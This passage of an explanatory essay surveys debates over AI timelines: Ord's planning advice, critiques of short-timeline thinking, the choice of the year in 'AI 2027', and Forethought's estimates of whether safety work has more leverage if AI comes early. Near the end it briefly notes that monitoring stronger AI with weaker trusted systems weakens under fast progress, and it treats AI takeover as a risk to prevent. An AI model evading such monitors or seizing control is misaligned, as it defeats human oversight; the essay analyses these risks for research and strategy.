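- If unemployment has passed 10%, voters may want politicians to slow AI down for its own sake, and laws that look impossible now could become popular.

Ord doesn't give probabilities for these possibilities, but because of them he advises people to be more open to ideas that couldn't work in today's politics, rely less on plans built around present circumstances, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead. The value of some projects depends greatly on when AI arrives. Ord says starting a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it's ten years away.

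He also thinks a late date weakens the case for compromising with those now in power. He worries about AI companies giving up their principles to please the current government, and about safety advocates doing the same to please the leading companies. The influence they gain may disappear when the government or the leading company changes, but their reputation for giving in could last. This reasoning has some force even if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right, because it gives about an even chance that AI able to automate white-collar work won't arrive before 2028. But a compromise that changes a decision in 2027 could be worth the lasting damage to reputation if that decision turns out to be the crucial one.

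Ord gives similar advice about public warnings. When people name a single year and nothing happens, others may dismiss them and everyone associated with them. In March 2026 he expected this to happen to some extent in 2027, because so many people had heard of *AI 2027* and taken its scenario for a firm prediction. Since then, its main authors have said that they do expect full automation of AI research that year, so the damage could be greater if the year passes without it.

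### Plans that should work at any date

Some people think the field spends far too much time on dates, because the useful actions are already clear. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close. She leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She thinks a strong plan should still work after most changes in the forecast, and that people who have to change strategy with every new model should have planned for more powerful models from the start.

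Elmore had also seen people make bad decisions because of timelines. Some gave up projects that would have had their greatest effect around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They counted only what a project would achieve at the end, and ignored the good it would do along the way and the chance that AI would arrive after their median date. In her own movement, for example, some people thought protests took too long and wanted to concentrate on going viral on social media. Elmore thought the protests were useful from the start, partly because they attracted attention online.

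Other forum users replied that many decisions do depend on the date. tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but listed several decisions that a better forecast would help with. Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions, and donors need to know whether to spend now or wait. Today's technical safety research will be worth more if the AI that matters resembles today's models. OscarD wrote that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party should lean towards the Republicans if transformative AI is likely by January 2029. After that, the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency.

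Even a campaign for a pause depends partly on timing. Another user, calebp, pointed out that campaigners have to decide how fast to spend their money and how to prepare for a serious AI accident that might change public opinion. Someone else raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time it was too clever, since campaigners gain influence by campaigning and the public needs time to get used to the idea. That may well be right, but it's a claim about how politics works, and knowing that AI is dangerous and close doesn't settle it. The date also mattered to Lifland and colleagues, who called the slowdown they wanted "incredibly urgent" if automated researchers were coming in 2027.

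Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours took a middle position. In his reply to Elmore, he agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month and should look for work that is useful across many scenarios. But he thought timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people in effective altruism should check whether their plans still made sense. He thought, for example, that general movement building had become less attractive compared with working directly on AI. He also wanted many people to stay on paths that would increase their influence into the 2030s, even though that influence might come too late.

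In the same discussion, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested that it matters whether AI is about 2, 5 or 20 years away, or much further, but that finer distinctions often don't matter. Since the evidence is weak, he would give each of these possibilities a decent probability and adjust them slightly as news arrives.

The Metaculus forecasts support Todd's advice against monthly changes. The median date for general AI shifted later by about three years during 2025, then most of the way back by mid-2026. Someone who changed plans with each shift would have slowed down and then sped up again, ending seven months from where they started. But small changes in one direction can also add up. Todd later found that the forecasts he had published in March 2025, a month before his reply to Elmore, had been too slow, even though many readers had accused him of believing the AI companies' hype.

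By Todd's standard, whether the November 2026 revisions should change someone's plans depends on what that person believed before. Kokotajlo was already planning for AI to arrive soon, and the revisions moved his date for automated AI research by a year or two. If someone who had shared Ord's forecast adopted the new one instead, their estimate of the chance that a five-year project would finish too late would probably rise from one in five to more than half.

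## The case that short timelines distort judgement

Someone who gives up Ord's forecast for an earlier one may be responding to evidence. They may also be copying people they admire, or reacting to a date that frightens them. Critics inside the field have argued since at least 2019 that motives like these largely explain such changes, and that people plan badly as a result. Some of their complaints are about why people come to expect AI soon, and others are about how that expectation affects people, even those with good reasons for it.

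These criticisms can show that a forecast deserves less trust than its popularity suggests, or that people respond to it badly. They don't show that AI is far away, because a belief can spread for poor reasons and still be true. Most of the critics' evidence is examples and personal observation. The exception is a small survey of whose forecasts people copy.

### Money and attention

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, made the best-known argument about incentives in a 2019 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates its ideas. She thought that people who promise AI soon attract more money, because funders prefer projects that seem likely to succeed. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project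 received more than a billion euros of EU backing, though many people considered it a failure by 2013.

Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan started a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme partly for the same reason. The Japanese project missed most of its ambitious goals. When it ended, some American computer scientists admitted privately to the *New York Times* that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more government support. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people argued that they had to build AGI before somebody less careful did.

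Taylor also thought the field punished doubters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research in 1965, remembered that colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated his view that deep learning couldn't reason on its own, some AI researchers replied that he should offer a solution. If critics have to propose a way to build AGI before anyone will listen, every criticism people listen to comes with a new reason to expect AGI soon. Secrecy made the problem worse. Taylor described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that publishing them would help others build it sooner.

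Taylor called this a "scam" but didn't think most of these people were consciously lying, so some readers objected that the word was unfair. One pointed out that most of the people they knew who argued for early dates worked at non-profits, and thought an equally persuasive essay could show a bias towards late dates. Someone else answered that non-profits and universities also benefit when a technology seems dangerous, because people then want their advice. A third reader thought the pressure among AI researchers was mostly towards late dates. Older researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and saying that AGI was far away made them look serious.

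Both sides have incentives, so it helps to check whose predictions came true. Company leaders arguably gain the most from predicting early dates, which may well have made them more optimistic. But in Todd's scoring they did better than the public and superforecasters, who had much less at stake.

Parts of Taylor's essay have aged badly. She said she would have written something very different, or nothing, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing, and she relied on Marcus's account of what deep learning couldn't do. Anthropic estimates that a deep-learning model now leads a substantial share of the company's AI research. One of the more sceptical people in the original discussion returned six years later to say that the AI boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. But Taylor had never ruled out AGI within 20 years. She also cited a survey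 in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and those ten years don't end until about 2029.

Taylor's complaint about secrecy applies more now than when she made it. METR's November 2026 assessment relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and a company can gain from seeming to be far ahead. This case is better than the one she described, because METR is an outside group that saw the evidence and published its own estimate, but readers still have to trust METR. In the 2019 discussion, someone suggested that forecasters with private reasons could at least publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast depends on those reasons, which would help readers decide how much to trust it.

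Taylor and the people who replied to her argued from cases. None of them measured how much money influences forecasts, which they could have done, for example, by comparing the grants received by people who forecast early dates with those received by people who forecast late ones.

### Counting the same forecast many times

Most people who give a date for AGI haven't worked it out themselves. In October 2022, Sam Clarke suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that nearly everyone's views came from the same ten or so people. It is reasonable for someone without time to study the question to defer to an expert, but people go wrong when they hear the same date from many acquaintances and treat each one as independent evidence.

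People can become far too confident if they count copied forecasts as independent evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI before 2030, and would double the odds after hearing one good forecaster predict it. One such forecast takes them to 67%. Five independent ones would multiply the odds by 32 and take them to 97%. But if four of the five forecasters had copied the first, the right answer would still be 67%. Someone who went to 97% anyway would also be slow to change their mind later, because they'd think they had much more evidence than they did.

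Clarke and a colleague then asked forum users whose timelines they relied on most, second most and third most. The 91 respondents most often named their own reasoning and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Few respondents gave much weight to Metaculus or to the large surveys of AI researchers.

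So a handful of names did dominate, as Clarke had feared, but many people also said they trusted their own judgement. The second finding may be inflated, because anyone could take part, respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as an independent view, and people on these forums admire independent thinking. A comment under Clarke's original post described how easily people can misjudge how independent their views are. When an impressive person gives technical reasons for an early date, a listener may believe they have weighed the reasons when they have mostly trusted the speaker, and may never have heard the reasons on the other side.

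Copying other people's timelines makes whichever view is already popular look better supported than it is, but the survey doesn't show that it makes timelines shorter. One forum user remembered Cotra's dates from about the time of the survey as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away. Since Cotra was the forecaster people copied most, deferring to others in 2022 probably led many of them to a later date than they would give today. Another commenter thought people might also have moved towards early dates partly because a sceptic they didn't respect, such as Marcus, argued for late ones.

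A copied forecast can also be right. One person who replied to Clarke recalled that around 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach some threshold. Almost none could explain why, except that smart people they trusted had said so. The person eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and about a year later it came true.

Clarke recommended that people say whose forecast they are using, and that anyone who asks about timelines also ask where the answer came from. This would also help with the forecasts of November 2026, because several of them rely on METR's work at Anthropic. Someone who hears from both Lifland's group and Jurkovic should count that work once, then add whatever each contributes separately. Clarke's survey took place a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whose views people copy now.

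### Living as if in an emergency

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose workshops on reasoning brought many people into AI safety. By 2020 she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were beginning to believe that AI might transform everything. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020), she guessed that coming to believe this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People who stop believing in God may wonder for a while whether it's worth getting up in the morning, because their reasons involved God. Atheists have good reasons too, but finding them can take work.

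She saw the same thing happen to ordinary habits. Some people worried whether they could ever buy a hot cocoa again, since the money might now do something important. Others went to the beach with friends because avoiding burnout was on their to-do list, then found that they couldn't enjoy it. People stopped studying mathematics or history for fun and lost interest in their day jobs. Some also concluded that, with so much at stake, a random MIRI employee must know better than they did what to do with their careers.

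Two years later, in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (Salamon, 2022), she asked when it makes sense to give such things up. It depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to finish a task might skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year shouldn't. It also depends on whether they know what to do. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly take a dull job with very long hours, because they know the money will solve the problem. When nobody has a reliable plan, wide knowledge, friendships and spare energy are more likely to be useful than whatever a person would gain by sacrificing them.

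Salamon thought the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She cared less about the date than about how poorly people understood what would make AI safe. She was especially critical of people who exhausted themselves on something like a random machine-learning internship because AI risk seemed urgent. She also wanted people to keep their hobbies and long-term personal goals, including having children. Around 2016 she had put off trying for a child, partly because she expected AI soon. She later connected this with a long period when she found it hard to care about anything.

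Her account of CFAR itself, *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025), is probably the best example of how this harmed an organisation. She wrote that she had been scared about AI risk all the time, even while teaching. Between 2012 and 2020 she mostly valued guests who might do AI safety research, give money or spread the group's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who could make or research things in ways CFAR couldn't, and the community of former guests became narrower too. Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week. The group now says it will close if it can't support itself without claiming a distant benefit for AI safety.

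Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety lab Redwood Research questioned Salamon's view of long hours. He suggested that some people are good enough for a particular job only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week. If many others will join the field later, such a person might do the most good by working that way, even if they then burn out and leave permanently. Salamon agreed that very long hours could make sense if one engineering project was nearly all that mattered and the work would be over in a year or two. But in 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because by then she would be a tiny part of the field. Thirteen years later, she still thought her contribution mattered.

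Another reader asked Salamon how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more good than an hour thinking about AI risk. This is a fair challenge. Her observations suggest that people do worse when they give up all their outside interests, but don't show how much of each interest is worth keeping. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they could achieve more if they asked more of themselves. He also disliked treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate subjects, since parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to prevent a catastrophe.

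The forecasts of late 2026 strengthen Shlegeris's case for some people. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, an engineer at an AI company who knows exactly which safety test to build could reasonably work very hard for a few months. Most people in the field have a much less precise idea of what to do, and even Jurkovic's detailed plan lasted less than two years.

It's harder to say how much of the behaviour Salamon describes comes from short timelines. The people she talked to were also reacting to the size of the stakes, and some would probably have stopped buying cocoa even if they'd thought AI was 25 years away. Effective altruism, which asks people to do as much good as they can, could have a similar effect without any forecast. One LessWrong user wrote in 2025 that he had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, and would do much the same if his timeline were five years shorter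 or 15 years longer. Salamon also didn't count how many people gave things up, and she mostly met people who had sought out CFAR or its circles.

### Fear as a motive

Valentine, another co-founder of CFAR, posted a more psychological criticism on LessWrong in the middle of 2025. He thought there was a real concern about AI, but that it wasn't the source of the desperate tone. Some people seemed almost excited by the horror, and he suggested that old emotional wounds made stories of doom attractive. He also suggested that ideas about AI spread partly according to how much doom they predicted. He compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher. If he was right, each year would feel more frightening than the last, whether or not the danger had grown. He proposed that if the world still looked much the same in 2028, people should calm down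 and examine how they had come to be so afraid.

One forum member pointed to the idea that AGI might be just one clever insight away, which had frightened people on the forum for as long as he had been there. A reader replied that the transformer had been a major advance in the meantime. Someone who thought in 2010 that AGI needed two more insights, and now thought it needed one, could have been right both times.

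Many replies criticized the choice of 2028. One regular user said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of the recorded forecasts were largely compatible with an uneventful 2027. Valentine hadn't known this, because he mostly heard people worry about the next few years. He accepted that he had misjudged the forecasts, but still asked what people could observe by 2028 that would distinguish growing danger from growing distress.

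One reply said it would be an encouraging sign that AI wouldn't rapidly improve itself if AI companies' methods improved more slowly even as their coding tools got better. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the opposite has happened, so at least some of the alarm in late 2026 is a response to evidence. Forecasts had also moved later during 2025, when progress looked slower, which is hard to explain if fear mainly drove them.

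A milder version of the criticism still holds, which is that people may spend more time on timelines than their decisions justify. One of Valentine's readers argued that dates matter much more to people emotionally than strategically. Elmore had made a similar complaint that April, but she thought people were enjoying themselves, because they wanted to have the right answer and guessing felt like a game. Another reader pointed out that if the world is about to end, nobody has to deal with overdue bills or dirty dishes. None of these explanations depends on old emotional wounds, and Valentine said he wasn't attached to that part of his theory.

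Someone else suggested that most people should relax more now and work harder as the end gets near, rather than sprint until 2028 and then rest. They made an exception for anyone who thought the end was less than two years away. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence, early 2028 if nobody slows development, is now less than two years away.

Nobody in the discussion had data on how common the fear was or how it affected forecasts. People described their own experiences, which varied. One participant thought AGI before 2030 was quite plausible but felt calm about it most of the time, until an announcement from an AI company made him check whether he'd been too optimistic.

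### The cost of a named year

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, was named for a year earlier than Kokotajlo's own median forecast. Lifland, a co-author, later explained that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing. He moved it to 2028 when they had a nearly finished draft, and changing the draft would have been a lot of work. Lifland's own median was 2031. They used Kokotajlo's view because they thought one person would design a better story than a committee, and the other authors found 2027 plausible enough to help.

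*AI 2027* did disclose some of this. In a comment under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo pointed to the first footnote on the scenario's front page. According to the footnote, the scenario's authors disagreed somewhat, their medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline, and the story showed roughly their most likely year. As far as he remembered, though, the footnote didn't give his own median of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote the separate timelines forecast, gave their medians there.

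One critic who commented on Ord's essay still found it a bit disingenuous to pick the most likely year. With medians of 2028 and 2031, the critic would have chosen 2029 or 2030. Lifland thought any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast was fine if the authors were open about it. He later added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his and Kokotajlo's. He said they hadn't explicitly chosen the date to attract attention, but he thought he had given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon.

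This last point came from Linch, another forum user, who also defended the date with an analogy. Someone might expect a project to take six months but, if asked to list every step, describe only four months of work, because the other two are for delays they can't predict individually. A story told step by step will likewise tend to finish earlier than its author's median estimate. The critic replied that, in that case, 2027 was the date AI would arrive if nothing went wrong, and readers would mistake it for the date the authors expected.

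They disagreed most about what to tell the public. The critic thought that even 2030 would sound very soon to most people, and expected many of them to dismiss the authors as "tech-bro idiots" if 2027 passed uneventfully. Because a later date would have kept the scenario relevant for longer, the critic thought public figures in AI should be a little conservative. Linch could imagine someone arguing instead that it's prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come much sooner than they expect, even if that is less than 50% likely.

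Both are reasonable, and both depend on how the public interprets a probability. Valentine doubted that most people could do much with a 10% chance of disaster. He thought they would round it down to "it won't happen" or up to "it will", so a widely shared scenario would make people expect by default something that was only possible. By 2028 they would either have forgotten it or be using it to dismiss other warnings. Ord makes a similar point about medians. He thinks most people treat a named year as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

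Being vague about dates doesn't fully protect a forecaster's credibility. One critic thought the title *AI 2027* would sacrifice credibility when the year came. Someone else in that discussion accused a writer who had only said "I don't know" of implying a median of 2028 to 2030 through everything else he wrote. The accuser thought that if AI comes after 2037, those hints will look worse than the dates Cotra stated openly. People can at least check afterwards how wrong an explicit forecast was.

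Forecasters could give a range instead. Ord suggested telling people that, according to the leading forecasters, transformative AI could come before 2030 and is more likely than not to come by 2040. Linch proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a forecast, as American universities do with admissions test scores. The critic of the 2027 date thought this would confuse more than 90% of the people he might talk to. A range is also much less memorable than a story. Lifland said in a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group had wanted to write a concrete scenario they believed was realistic, partly because people would find it more compelling to read all the way through.

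A forum user called titotal published a long critique of the group's timelines model, complaining that it had very little empirical support. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their main conclusion but accepted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. For example, they had promoted a graph that wasn't close to what their model typically produced in runs where superhuman coders arrived in March 2027. Lifland also largely agreed with titotal's practical advice that people mostly shouldn't do things that would backfire badly if AI came late, though he thought they still needed at least a rough idea of the probabilities to plan well.

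Nobody can yet say how much harm the title has done, because 2027 hasn't begun. The early date looks much less strange than it did in 2025, because Kokotajlo now considers full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not during 2027. If he's right, the people who wanted an early warning will have a strong case. But his forecast still leaves nearly an even chance that the year will end without it, and in that case the authors will have wrongly predicted 2027 twice.

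## Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

Whether work on existential risk has more leverage if AI comes soon is harder to settle than when AI will come. We will eventually know whose predictions about 2027 were right, but nobody will be able to observe how 2035 would have differed with a few more safety researchers.

It helps to separate the quantities involved. For people trying to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humanity, the value of aiming at a scenario is

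probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The second and third terms together make up the leverage. People who argue for focusing on early scenarios usually appeal to the second term, on the grounds that few people are working on a serious danger. The third term gets less attention, though it matters just as much to the result. For example, if people prevent a takeover in 2027 and a dictator then uses AI to rule the world, they will have saved much less than they hoped.

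In a research note that Forethought published in January 2026, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill tried to estimate the third term. They discussed the second term without putting numbers on it and deliberately left out the first.

### Three dates and two kinds of work

The Forethought note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies is very probably the first to automate it. Most governments and industries have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers AI. The safety field is fairly rich from investments in AI companies, but has no time to spend most of the money well. By 2035, people have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about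 equally likely to lead. The safety field has had many more years to work out what to do, but may lack good ways to spend its money if the important work has moved to China.

Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if it comes late than if it comes early. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Better software takes effect fastest, and AI will probably automate software work first. Also, if each improvement is difficult, both automation and the progress after it will take longer.

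They then distinguish preventing a takeover from improving a future in which no takeover happens, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, combines the two:

gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. K is how good the future is if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). b marks the values without the extra effort, and x marks the values with it. The first part of the sum is the gain from preventing a takeover, and the second part is the gain from a better future.

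Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% and the future would then be worth 0.21. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.0021 to the expected value. Raising the future's value by 0.01 adds 0.006, though that may be much harder. A greater danger of takeover leaves more risk to reduce, but it also makes work on improving the future more likely to be wasted.

### How good the future would be

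To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one, and that any of four failures in the next century would probably rule such a future out:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources.
- A war, an engineered pandemic or some other catastrophe kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
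- Too few people have values that would lead them somewhere good, even after plenty of reflection.
- People fix their values too early, fall for corrupting ideas, or can't strike bargains with those who want something different.

Each of them guessed the chance of avoiding each of four failures, given that people had avoided the earlier ones, and multiplied the four chances together. Avoiding all four might still not lead to a near-best future, but they had no strong view on how the chance that it would varied with the date, so they set that chance to 1 for every date. This makes every result too high without changing the comparison between dates.

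| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
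| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

MacAskill's totals are much lower mainly because he puts some weight on the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. But the choice between dates depends on the ratio between each person's totals for the two dates. A future after automation in 2035 is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much as one after automation in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. These are the note's thresholds of 29% and 54% more risk reduction.

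By the same method, focusing on 2045 is better than focusing on 2035 only if it reduces risk by over 58% more on MacAskill's figures, or over 93% more on Taylor's. Taylor's total for 2045 seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the four probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers the 93% to about 75% and does not change the order of the dates.

### Adding the probabilities

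These thresholds settle the choice only if 2027 and 2035 are equally likely. Otherwise, each threshold has to be multiplied by how many times as likely 2035 is. If 2035 is twice as likely, Taylor's 1.29 doubles to about 2.6, so someone would have to reduce takeover risk about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one to make 2027 the better target. The table gives this multiple for other odds.

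| How likely the scenarios are | Needed on Taylor's figures | Needed on MacAskill's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 three times as likely as 2027 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 2035 twice as likely | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Equally likely | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 2027 twice as likely | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 2027 four times as likely | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Each date stands for a range of years, since nobody gives much probability to 2035 alone. Ord's forecast for transformative AI gives about 10% to the first three years and 30% to the years from 2031 to 2038. If 2027 stands for the first range and 2035 for the second, his forecast fits the top row. The bottom row might suit someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that AI will probably match the best human researchers during 2027. If they gave 60% to that year and 15% to the middle of the 2030s, they should aim at 2027 even if they could achieve only 40% as much as by aiming at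 the later date.

Moving from Ord's row to the bottom one changes the threshold by a factor of 12, while swapping Taylor's figures for MacAskill's changes it by only about a fifth. The note is a good reason to stop assuming that early scenarios have more leverage, but the answer still depends much more on the forecast.

*Timelines to what?*, an essay on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since some come before a technical milestone and others, such as how to use the AI, come after it. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough split, with 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because the problem is more neglected and easier to plan for now, and divides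 the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

The multipliers therefore nearly triple the share of the earliest period, but there is little evidence for them. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they could be totally wrong. The multipliers also leave out the value of the future. If futures after 2029–2036 are worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much as earlier ones, the share for the years before 2029 falls from 44% to 35–40%. This adjustment is rough because Greenblatt's idea of importance may already include some of the same considerations.

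### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Forethought says that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. It advises researchers and policymakers who already know the subject to aim at the near end of that range, and funders to aim at the far end. It advises people who want to improve a future without a takeover to think about scenarios more than ten years away.

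The answer is different for researchers than for funders because, in an early scenario, the field lacks people who can be useful immediately and can't train many more in time. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that an experienced researcher could reduce risk by 30 to 50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one. That would be about enough to favor focusing on the 2027 scenario if the two dates were equally likely.

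They don't calculate the difference, but their growth figures allow a rough check. They report that effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25% a year, which over eight years would make the field two to six times as large. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, that researcher is worth two to six times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. That is comfortably above both thresholds when the dates are equally likely. If 2035 is twice as likely, the researcher should aim at 2027 only if growth is above about 13% a year on Taylor's figures, or 15% on MacAskill's.

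Funders have nearly the opposite problem, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when there's no time to start organisations or train their staff. With more time, the money can earn returns and the field can develop projects to spend it on. If AI also improves more slowly after automating research, funders may have a long period in which they can pay for AI researchers that match humans but remain under human control. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting anyone. This would help much less in a 2027 scenario, where superintelligence might follow automated research within months.

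The value of work on the quality of the future depends mainly on whether there will be a future to improve. Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is more likely to be avoided if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on the problem, society will know more and AI will probably improve more slowly. They don't estimate how much more likely. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were, for example, 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one, the same improvement would count for a third more in the 2045 scenario.

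But they aren't sure that people could achieve the same improvement in 2045. People would understand the problems better by then, since researchers have only studied dangers such as AI-enabled coups in depth for a few years, but they would probably have less influence. Many people in the safety field now work at or with the leading AI companies, so even an unusual concern like the welfare of digital minds gets some attention. A government or Chinese project would be harder to influence. Losing half their influence would more than cancel the extra third, so this is the least certain part of the advice.

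In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney agrees that people with the same forecast should specialise in different periods. He thinks people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should concentrate on very early scenarios, and school pupils on later ones. He finds the case for acting on early dates a bit stronger overall, and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which the AI has a 30% chance of existing. For Ord, that would be about 2033. Someone who gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, as Greenblatt roughly does, would plan around early 2029. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, but it's a convenient way to favour early dates without ignoring the rest of a forecast.

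### How much the estimates can support

Taylor and MacAskill warn that their methods are rough, and that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have found that the future is most valuable if automation comes early. They first expected later automation to be better, because early automation seemed so chaotic, but became much less sure when they thought about China. They consider their main contribution to be the reminder that the calculation should include the value of the future.

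The order in the table is fragile. In the first two rows, which cover concentrated power and other catastrophes, 2035 beats 2027 by only about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Nearly all the rest of the advantage comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor describes his numbers in both as guesses that are hard to justify explicitly, and MacAskill is particularly unsure of the last row. The two sets of estimates also aren't independent, because MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments, that people may need a powerful state to protect them from overwhelmingly persuasive ideas. This would count in favour of a future led by China.

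In most other respects, the Forethought note treats Chinese leadership as bad for the future, because it would more often leave a handful of people in control. Taylor estimates that if AI automates research by 2027, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a lead so large that nobody could resist it, and China has a 10% chance. American dominance would lead to a coup about 22% of the time, and Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. The United States therefore contributes 19 percentage points of risk and China contributes 5. By 2045, the chance of dominance is 50% for China and 35% for the United States, and the chance that American dominance leads to a coup is 7%, so China contributes about 25 points and the United States 2.

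The result is fairly sensitive to the assumption about China. Taylor gives China a 30% chance of dominance in the 2035 scenario. If the chance were 10%, and nobody dominated in the remaining cases, the threshold for preferring 2027 would rise from 29% to about 46%. If China's chance were 50% and America's 35%, as in the 2045 scenario, the threshold would fall to around 17%. The full effect could be larger, because China also affects the guesses about values and reflection.

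Recent news is little help in choosing between these numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Nvidia, having already halted sales of AI chips to China, had also stopped supplying four countries in Southeast Asia. But it also lists reports that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips had turned up in Chinese data centres without American approval. The 10% for 2027 may also be too low, because Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Shifting 20 percentage points of the chance of dominance in 2027 from America to China would raise Taylor's threshold to about 40%, although a stolen model seems more likely to let China catch up than dominate.

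The assumption that early automation would mean very fast progress has more support than it did in January, because METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. But as Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to messier work.

Fast progress makes an early takeover more likely, but it may also make one harder to prevent. Many of the most practical defences use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and they work less well if the stronger systems quickly become much more capable. In Delaney's account, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early scenarios and concentrate on those, while someone who thinks it is very likely may decide that the early scenarios are nearly hopeless and that extra effort will help more in later ones. Taylor and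 MacAskill mention one reason to be less pessimistic about early dates, which is that today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. This may make it easier to give them human values than it would be with a later kind of AI that learned, say, by playing strategy games.

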